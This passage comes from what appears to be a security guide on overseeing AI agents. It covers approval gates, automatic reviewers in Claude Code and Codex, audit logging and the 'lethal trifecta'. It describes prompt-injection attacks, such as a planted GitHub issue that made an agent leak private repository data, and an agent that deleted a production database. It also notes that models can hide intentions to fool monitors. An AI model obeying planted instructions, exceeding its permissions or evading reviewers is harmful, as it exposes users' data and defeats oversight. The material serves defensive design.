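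The testers were also not working on their own projects, and someone whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. A more important difference is that a real user knows things a tester does not, such as whether a colleague is still using a server. This knowledge matters most in ambiguous cases, but the study used only clearly dangerous commands.

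The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Unless the vendor randomised when that command appeared, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the fall, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

The comparison of flagged sessions is the weakest evidence. It covers only users who let Anthropic use their data, and only sessions that already looked suspicious. Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes production changes, so manual sessions may include more work that could seriously damage a live system. That could explain some or all of the difference.

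### When a gate pays for itself

The earlier break-even calculation compared the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. Since reviewers miss most dangerous commands, the calculation also needs their detection rate. A gate pays for itself when:

chance of harm × unrecovered loss × chance the reviewer catches it > cost of the review

Suppose one call in 10,000 would cause an unrecovered loss of $50,000, and each review takes $0.50 worth of someone's time. Without a gate, the expected loss is $5 per call. The gate saves whatever share of that the reviewer catches:

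| Human reviewer | Share caught | Value of the gate per call | Value minus the $0.50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | $0.85 | $0.35 |
| Study average | 13.6% | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 | −$0.25 |

The approval gate is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 10% of bad calls. If fatigue causes the fall in detection, extra prompts can push the catch rate below that threshold, even though the action being reviewed is just as dangerous.

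Approving without reading takes less than $0.50 of a reviewer's time. If a quick click costs only $0.05, the gate still breaks even when the reviewer catches 5% of bad calls, but the other 95% go through. Breaking even is therefore not enough for an action that could ruin the company. For example, losing the coffee company's order database would cost $200,000. At the same one-in-10,000 chance, a gate with a tired reviewer is worth $1.00 per deletion, twice its cost, but it would stop only 5% of bad deletions.

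For Tier 1 operations, requiring approval nearly always costs more than it saves. Correcting one wrong phone number might cost $2. If one edit in 100 were wrong and the reviewer caught every mistake, approval would save two cents per edit. Tier 0 and Tier 1 operations should therefore run without approval.

### Automatic review as a middle layer

An AI model can check many of the actions that need review but don't need a person's approval. Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example. It lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run unchecked. It also keeps narrow permissions that the user has already set, such as one for running a code formatter, but ignores blanket permissions that would let the agent run any code. Most other actions go to the reviewing model, including tasks that the agent hands to another agent.

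Anthropic's account from March 2026 describes two stages:

1. The reviewing model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
2. If it flags the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons through the decision before answering. This stage rescues many harmless actions that the first one flagged.

If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

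The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action, and leaving out the results keeps most planted instructions away from the reviewer. A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if one looks like an attack.

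The reviewer is instructed to judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, for example, the reviewer should assess the commands in the script. It should also treat anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. A user who asks "can we fix this?" has not yet given permission for a fix.

Anthropic measured the errors at each stage:

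| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant to allow.

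Even a 0.4% false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than real catches if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the reviewer would block about 40 harmless ones and, on average, 0.8 dangerous ones. If every block went to the user, they would see nearly 50 false alarms for each real one and would probably start approving blocked actions without looking. Returning the block to the agent avoids this, because after a false alarm the agent usually only has to try again.

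### What has changed since March

By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The reviewer also now receives more information about the action's target. For example, before the agent uploads code, auto mode checks whether the destination is public or private, because that can determine whether the upload is routine or a leak.

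Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Some attacks in the second round came from a set Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement was not limited to known examples. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the 7% does not estimate how much auto mode misses in ordinary use.

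Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists what the reviewer blocks by default, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, granting other people access and sending sensitive data outside. Most of these would be in Tier 2 or Tier 3, so a company that rates its own operations will often agree with the defaults. But the list cannot account for a company's particular circumstances, such as a storage volume that also contains its only backups.

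Auto mode has also spread quickly. On 14 August, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps on the same subscriptions the following week. Anthropic says that by early December, new versions of Claude Code started in auto mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor, whatever the subscription.

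The October change matters because the August evidence is about Claude Code. Programmers can usually reverse a bad edit, but people use general-purpose apps for things like sending email. Even if the reviewer misses the same share of actions in those apps, the missed actions could cause more unrecovered loss.

### OpenAI's Codex compared

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a similar feature called Auto-review, released in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Internet access is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex must ask for approval to do anything the sandbox forbids. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the feature has a second agent answer these requests instead of a person and leaves the sandbox's limits unchanged.

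*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

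| | Claude Code's auto mode (March 2026) | Codex's Auto-review (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, searches and edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Goes to the reviewer | Most other actions | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Blocked in real use | 0.4% of harmless actions | 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

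In the last row, OpenAI's reviewer was tested on cases that researchers made up and Anthropic's on cases from real sessions, so the row does not show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The third row is also only a rough comparison, because some of the requests OpenAI's reviewer refused were presumably dangerous.

The more useful difference is in the first row. A sandbox enforces its limits through ordinary software, so the reviewing model has to judge only requests that go beyond them. But this means the reviewer never checks harmful actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. They also report that testers misled the reviewer, and they warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

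Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against versions from July 2026. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so they may no longer apply.

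In the same evaluation's runs without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded, so auto mode had little left to stop. The OpenAI figures are therefore better evidence of what a reviewer adds. With full access and no review, 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so the sandbox and Auto-review together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

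### Where automatic review is not enough

In a blog post about auto mode becoming the default, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe, and that auto mode is better. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He would like more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop certain attacks that come through outside software. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

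Willison's objection is a strong argument for narrow credentials, but an agent that has to send email still needs some review. The objection applies most clearly to Tier 3, where a single miss can be disastrous and the agent rarely needs a standing credential.

Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March, it wrote that replacing careful manual approval with auto mode was "arguably a regression". The August study measured how people typically review and did not test people who had time and a reason to be careful, so its results do not contradict this advice.

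Some experienced users already divide their work this way. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies. At Gusto, a software company, Chad Kunsman uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, personally checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose satisfied customers, so the interviews are poor evidence that auto mode is safe, but they show that these engineers make exceptions for live systems and messages to other people, which also put many operations in Tier 2 or Tier 3.

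The break-even rule gives the catch rate a human reviewer needs to justify a second check. In the $50,000 example, an automatic reviewer that catches 89% leaves an expected loss of $0.55 per call. A person whose review costs $0.50 would have to catch 91% of what the automatic reviewer misses, so adding one is rarely worthwhile. For the $200,000 database, the remaining expected loss is $2.20, and the person needs to catch only 23%. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so a human gate for Tier 3 needs to work much better than an ordinary permission prompt.

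### Designing gates for Tiers 2 and 3

The coffee company could set up its gates like this:

| Operation | Tier | Who reviews it | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email to a customer | 2 | The automatic reviewer, or a person if there is an attachment | The address, the text and any attachments |
| Edit more than 20 customer records in an hour | 2 | One person, once for the whole batch | The number of records, with old and new values |
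| Deploy to production | 2 | One person, once for the whole plan | The list of changes and how to reverse them |
| Delete production storage | 3 | Two people | What the storage contains and which backups would survive |
| Pay a new supplier | 3 | Two people | The amount, the account and where the bank details came from |

#### Show the target and the effect

The request that deleted PocketOS's database contained the operation name, volumeDelete, and the volume's ID. A reviewer shown only those details would have had to recognise the live database from its ID. A better approval prompt would read "Permanently delete the production database and its backups, which 12 other services use" (the 12 is invented). The approval software should get these facts from the hosting company rather than from the agent, because PocketOS's agent misidentified the target as part of staging and would have described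 it that way to the reviewer.

The approval prompt for an email should show the recipient's full address and whether the recipient is outside the company. For a payment, it should show whether the company has paid that account before. Unusual details should come first, because a reviewer may stop reading partway through a long list of routine ones.

#### Approve plans where possible

Suppose the coffee company has to tell 40 customers about a faulty part. Approving each email separately would take a lot of time, and the reviewer would probably be paying little attention by the last few. Instead, the agent can submit one plan containing the text and the list of 40 addresses. Once a person approves it, the gate's software lets those emails through and holds anything else, such as an email to a 41st address or one with different text.

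Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent can explore a project but normally cannot edit its files until the user approves a plan. Anthropic says that once the agent proposes a plan, the user can let it continue in auto mode, review each edit or send the plan back for more work. Approval changes the mode for the whole session, so it is less strict than a gate that permits only the listed calls.

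People may read plans more carefully than single prompts, but they can still be too easily persuaded. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 analysts who each worked with an AI agent on a statistical problem. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected if it had no influence. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

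The trial shows that a person's approval may add little independent judgment when the agent has argued for its own proposal. The reviewer of a Tier 3 action should therefore check something the agent did not write, such as the supplier's original invoice. The trial does not show that the analysts would have accepted a dangerous plan, because both options were defensible.

#### Let operators decide what needs approval

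ASD's ACSC advises that designers or operators should make this decision, but the advice works only if software enforces it. In Claude Code, a company can write an "ask" rule for a tool, which forces a prompt in every mode, including, according to Anthropic, the one that otherwise skips nearly all checks. An organisation can also set individual tools in its connections to "ask". The coffee company could do this for its payment tool, and the prompt would appear even if an employee had chosen auto mode.

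An agent must not be able to change the list of actions that need approval. ASD's ACSC recommends a related precaution, preventing agents from modifying their own privileges. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's policy for its own use of Codex requires the sandbox, allows expected internet addresses, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A reviewing agent handles requests within that policy.

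An approval should also apply only to the exact call the reviewer saw. ASD's ACSC warns that an attacker can exploit an old authorisation if the system does not check again before each action. If the agent changes the bank account after a person has approved a payment, the gate should require a new approval. The one-use credentials described earlier enforce this well. If nobody answers within a set time, the gate should block the call.

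#### Use a second person for the gravest actions

ASD's ACSC recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. Similar reasoning applies to adding a second person, though ACSC doesn't specifically call for one. If two people each catch half of all bad requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. If they tend to miss the same requests, as the testers and auto mode did, the second person adds much less.

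The two reviewers should therefore check different things. For a payment to a new supplier, one can confirm that the company owes the money, while the other calls the supplier on a phone number that did not come from the invoice or the agent. For a deletion, one can confirm that nobody needs the data, while the other tests that a backup can be restored. These checks take much longer than clicking a button. If they cost $20 per payment and reliably prevent an $8,000 loss, they save money when more than one payment in 400 would otherwise go wrong. A small company that pays a new supplier twice a month would spend $40 a month on these checks, which it can easily afford.

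The company can test its approval gates by running a harmless version of Anthropic's study. Every month or so, someone can submit a fake request, such as a payment to an unknown account, and see whether the reviewers stop it. The payment system must be unable to carry out the request, and the reviewers should know that such tests happen but not when. If they approve several fakes, the company should redesign the approval prompt or assign the reviewing to an employee with more time.

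## What should be logged, and in how much detail?

Some bad calls get through approval gates, and Tier 0 and Tier 1 operations run without a gate. After a bad call runs, a log can alert staff to harm while they can still undo it, for example by reversing a deletion within its 48-hour window. The log also helps them reconstruct what happened, and it can establish who was responsible if it records who set the task, which agent acted and who approved the action.

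*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. The company cannot undo the disclosure, but it still needs to know which records the agent read, whether the agent broke a rule and whose instructions it was following.

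Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. If an agent logs in as its owner, its actions appear in the log as the owner's, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

### What a useful record contains

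In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a log lists a database query but not what the agent asked for or what came back. In another, the log includes an email but omits that a rule blocked the first version, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those steps, an investigator can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the rule.

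Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can check compliance from the log, however many events it contains. For example, a list of a thousand payments with no approval field does not show whether anyone approved them.

Two of the coffee company's records might look like this (all details invented):

| Field | Tier 1: edit a customer record | Tier 3: pay a new supplier |
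|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September, 10:02:11 | 14 September, 15:40:07 |
| User | Priya, repairs | Marcus, accounts |
| Agent | Customer service agent, version 12 | Accounts agent, version 5 |
| Credential | Customer-record token no. 31 | One-use payment token no. 88 |
| Operation | Edit record | Pay supplier |
| Target | Customer 2207, live database | Northfield Parts, account ending 4471 |
| Arguments | Phone number changed, version 8 to version 9 | $8,000 for invoice 1093 |
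| Result | Saved | Bank accepted the payment, with its reference number |
| Approval | Not required | Lena confirmed the debt at 15:21; Omar phoned the supplier at 15:34 |
| What the agent had read | Not recorded | Invoice 1093, from an email received on 11 September |

The credential row identifies the token without containing it, because anyone who could read a token in the log could use it. The edit record points to the customer database's version history, so the log doesn't need its own copy of the phone number.

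The software that runs the agent should write these records, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong (Shah and Kathrotia, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The approval field should also record how many times the agent has used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents could carry out one approved action several times when they retried a step or resumed after a crash.

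*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) stores the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, since a gate or a faulty tool may change the action before it runs. It also keeps the approval prompt, so an investigator can see what the reviewer was shown.

### A basic record for every call

Unlike an approval request, a basic record of a call takes none of a reviewer's attention. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At 10,000 calls a day, the records would take up about 5 megabytes a day, or just under 2 gigabytes a year. Having a person review the same calls at $0.50 each would cost $5,000 a day.

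Logging every call also helps when an operation has been assigned to the wrong tier. PocketOS's domain token and Prisma's "migrate diff" command both looked harmless, so a company that logged only Tier 2 and Tier 3 operations could easily have had no record of either deletion.

The basic record needs the time, user, agent, credential, operation, target and result. Beyond that, Surapani and colleagues mention capturing full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. The coffee company could use these settings:

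| | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra detail | None | Arguments, with pointers to private data | The exact message or change | Also what the agent had read and what the approvers saw |
| Keep the detail for | Not applicable | Six months | One year | As long as the company's accounts |
| Alert a person when | The number of calls jumps | Edits exceed 20 in an hour | The agent retries a blocked call | The agent requests any call |
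| Protection against tampering | Hash chain | Hash chain | Hash chain, with a daily copy elsewhere | Signed records, copied elsewhere at once |

These retention periods are judgements, and other laws may require different ones. Detailed logs should last longer than a problem takes to surface. The attackers in the Drift token theft first broke in about five months before they exported customers' data, so logs kept for only 30 days would have lost the start of the attack. The basic record is small enough to keep for at least a year in every tier.

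### Protecting the log from tampering

ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this. The agencies therefore advise isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

Other people or programs might still alter the records. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, a log that accepts only additions, a hash chain and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a record, and it changes if the record changes. In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone alters record 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 51. An intruder could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so the company should regularly copy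 the latest hash to a place the intruder can't reach.

Chaining adds so little overhead that the coffee company can log all four tiers in one chain instead of keeping separate logs. Signatures are worth adding for Tier 3 because they let an outsider, such as a bank, check a record without relying on the company's systems.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash-chained log on simulated agent activity and detected every edited, deleted or reordered record, with no false alarms. A well-built hash chain should achieve this, but it protects only records already in the log. An intruder who controls the machine can still add false records, and the system does not guarantee that every action is logged.

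A second log, kept by the provider, can record some of what the first one misses. PocketOS's agent wrote its own request to Railway, so a log that covered only prepared tools would have missed the deletion, but a log of requests at the hosting company would have included it. ASD's ACSC recommends using several independent monitoring systems and checking them against each other. Even matching logs can mislead, because an attacker who takes over a trusted agent leaves records that look legitimate. Alerts should therefore depend on what the agent does, such as paying an unfamiliar account, as well as on whose credential it uses.

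### Private data and secrets

A detailed log may contain customers' personal data, users' instructions and details of the agent's permissions. Surapani and colleagues warn that this makes the log a valuable target. It may also contain a password if the agent passed one to a tool or read one in a file. The logging software should remove known secrets before it saves a record.

Hashing does not always protect private data, because someone could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. For fixed identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. They also suggest keeping any full text that investigators need in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

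Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each event with a separate key and store the encrypted content outside the hash chain. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive only the keys for those three. Because the chain contains only a hash of the content, a company should also be able to delete private data at the end of its retention period without breaking the chain.

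### Recording everything without reading everything

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to "monitor all agent operations, including internal processes". The same guidance warns that agents' logs are very large and often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight, so meaningful information is hard to find. Organisations can still monitor everything if people don't have to read every record. The guidance recommends storage-efficient logging and a combination of automated analysis and human review. Software can record every call in the same format and check it against fixed rules, while people see only the alerts and the records they search for.

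Log format makes a large difference to those searches. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for decisions by automatic safety checks, every result from a search by field was relevant, compared with 1.3% of results from a text search of ordinary logs. For tasks that one agent had passed to another, the figures were 100% and 7.7%. The data was synthetic, but text searches for common words often return irrelevant results in practice too.

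The advice to log internal processes is harder to follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some model providers' contracts may forbid logging it. For the coffee company, a reasonable compromise is to keep the reasoning behind Tier 2 and Tier 3 calls for a few weeks, where the provider allows it. The reasoning could help investigators decide where to look after an incident, but the record of the agent's actions is better evidence.

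Screenshots need similar limits. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand text records take about half a megabyte, while a thousand full screenshots take hundreds of megabytes or more. Logs of agents that control a browser may still need screenshots, because nobody can retrieve an earlier view of a changing page. Cropping them saves space and removes some private data.

### What better records can detect

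In a long task, the cause of a bad tool call may lie many steps earlier. The software may shorten a long conversation and drop one of the user's instructions, or save text from a malicious web page in the agent's memory, where it affects a later session. Shah and Kathrotia propose logging each transfer of information between the conversation, the agent's memory and outside systems, along with the information's source.

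The test used 240 simulated runs, half normal and half with a deliberate fault. The six kinds of fault included dropped instructions, reused approvals and planted text with a forged source.

| What the log recorded | Faults detected | False alarms in normal runs | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard software tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
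| Movements of information, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| The same, with extra checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Standard tracing kept no lasting record of approvals, so it flagged legitimate actions that someone had approved. This happened often enough that a company running 100 normal tasks a day would get 35 false alarms.

The improvement is very large partly because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their records are designed to catch. A log of tool calls would probably do better on simpler failures, such as PocketOS's deletion, where the call itself was harmful. The test also can't measure how common these faults are in real use.

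The results are more useful for deciding which fields to keep. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the fields that trace where information came from, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing approval details and links to saved states instead reduced it to 65.0%. This supports recording what the agent read before a Tier 3 call, especially since a planted instruction may have caused the call.

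### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring by the supplier and the organisation using it. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, for only one class of biometric systems, so suppliers of other high-risk systems have to work out which fields serve these purposes.

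Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law requires them to keep.

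High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Surapani and colleagues stress that a system used in one of these fields is not automatically high-risk. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that do not materially influence a decision, unless the system profiles people. The duties in these articles would probably not apply to the coffee company's agent while it books repairs and answers customers, but they probably would apply to an agent that ranked job applicants.

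As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the start date for the uses listed above from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The duties cover systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

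## What changes when several low-risk tools are combined?

A tier describes one operation, but an agent usually holds several tools at once and can pass information between them. Suppose the coffee company's agent reads incoming email and looks up customer records, both Tier 1, and sends replies, which is Tier 2. A stranger emails about a grinder and includes an instruction to look up other customers and put their details in the reply. If the agent obeys, each call looks ordinary, because the credentials permit it and no record changes. Together, the calls disclose many customers' personal details to the stranger, which the company counts as a Tier 3 loss. The record token doesn't permit bulk export, but that only slows the theft, because the agent can look up customers one at a time.

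### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for this danger. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three abilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away

The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. One connection can supply several of the abilities. A mailbox, for example, holds private data, and anyone who knows its address can put text into it. An agent that can load a web page or an image can leak data in the URL it requests, even without a tool for sending messages.

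Whether a tool is dangerous depends on what else the agent has access to. The Model Context Protocol Blog makes this point about a tool for searching email and concludes that the risk is a property of the session, meaning one continuous run of the agent, including everything it has read and every tool it can use. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that uses a malicious calendar event, a calendar connection and a tool that runs code.

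The code tool matters most in that chain. Unless restricted, a program can read the files on a machine, download a web page and send data anywhere, so this tool alone can supply all three abilities. It may also be built into the application, and a list of the connections the user added would then not include it.

### The GitHub demonstration

On GitHub, anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository (a store of code), while private repositories are open only to people the owner chooses. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a May 2025 test on an account with both kinds. The researchers posted an issue containing planted instructions on the public repository. Acting as the account's owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it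 in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked information included the fictional owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

GitHub's official MCP server supplied all three abilities and worked as designed, so Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by fixing the server. The application asked for approval of each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow". Invariant Labs sells tools that detect such attacks and ran this one on its own demonstration account, so the case shows that the attack was possible but doesn't show that it was common.

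In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This helps protect one valuable kind of data, but a salary in an ordinary sentence doesn't look like a token, so the scan would probably have missed much of what leaked in the demonstration.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turns a similar idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

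- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check. The rule was modelled on a 2019 guideline for Chromium's programmers, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Chromium Docs*. The guideline allows at most two of these three: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

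Meta gives three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders (no A), run in a test environment without real data (no B), or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft (no C).

Willison's trifecta covers only data theft, while Meta's rule also covers damage, so it applies when a planted instruction makes an agent delete a database, even though no data leaves. Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three abilities, but Meta allows it under supervision. Ordinary permission prompts would be weak supervision, as Anthropic's study of testers showed, and Meta warns that a user may confirm blindly.

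### Harm that needs only two of the three

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked the rule but objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, if the coffee company's agent reads public comments and posts on the company's page, a planted comment could make it announce a false product recall.

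Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test area. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". His reply answers the objection, because the company's public page counts as a sensitive system and the agent therefore has all three properties. But the company then has to decide which systems are sensitive, which takes the same judgment about consequences as assigning tiers.

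Combining access with the power to act can also cause harm without an attacker, as at PocketOS. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a milder example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email, which includes a message from Priya containing early sales figures and one from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. The agent might send them to him to be helpful. Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, so complying with it is no reason to lower an operation's tier.

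A newer objection is that models are now too hard to trick for any of this to matter. After auto mode's clean result in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". The result is impressive, but earlier defences also looked strong until attackers could adapt to them. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, repeatedly revised their attacks on 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

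If a filter stops 95% of attacks and an attacker sends 50 differently worded emails, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the attempts are independent. Better models are a good reason to relax limits where the worst outcome is a nuisance, but it is still safer to make theft of the customer list impossible.

### Taking one ability away

The simplest remedy is to split the work into separate sessions so that no session can both read strangers' email and access customer records. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have kept the agent in its demonstration out of the private repositories.

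One drawback of separating sessions is that an agent starting afresh loses what it has learned, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. Separation can also fail if planted text passes between sessions through the agent's memory, as Shah and Kathrotia warn. Separate sessions should therefore not share a memory, and anything passed between them should be a fixed value, such as an order number.

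An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. It may have read a planted instruction by then, but it can no longer send anything out.

Software companies fixed almost all of the published attacks that Willison lists in the same way, by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. The coffee company could leave emails as drafts or allow replies only to the address in a customer's record. Meta suggests limiting an agent to web addresses that a trusted source returned, because an address the agent composes itself can contain stolen data.

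Another option is to restrict the agent with a sandbox, as Codex does, or with a network limit that allows connections only to listed addresses. If the coffee company runs its code tool in a sandbox that holds only the current task's files and has no internet access, an agent that follows a planted instruction can read only those files and can't send them out. A browser that isn't logged in to any account can visit untrusted websites without exposing the user's mail.

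A list of permitted addresses can still let data out. In the GitHub demonstration, the data left through GitHub, which any agent working there has to reach. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to web requests. Rules work better there than on the agent's clicks and keystrokes, because the request shows what the agent is trying to do.

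### Taint tracking

Permanent limits apply even in sessions where nothing dangerous has come in. Taint tracking tightens the controls only when the content calls for it. Microsoft describes three steps, which would work like this when the coffee company's agent reads a stranger's email and then the record of a customer, Dana:

1. Label the data. Software attaches two labels to everything the agent takes in, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. The stranger's email is untrusted. Dana's record is readable by the staff and Dana.
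2. Carry the labels forward. Anything the agent writes from several sources is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read it.
3. Check before acting. Before each call, the software compares the labels with a rule for that tool and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. Sending Dana's details to the stranger fails the check, because the session has read untrusted text and the stranger is not among the permitted readers.

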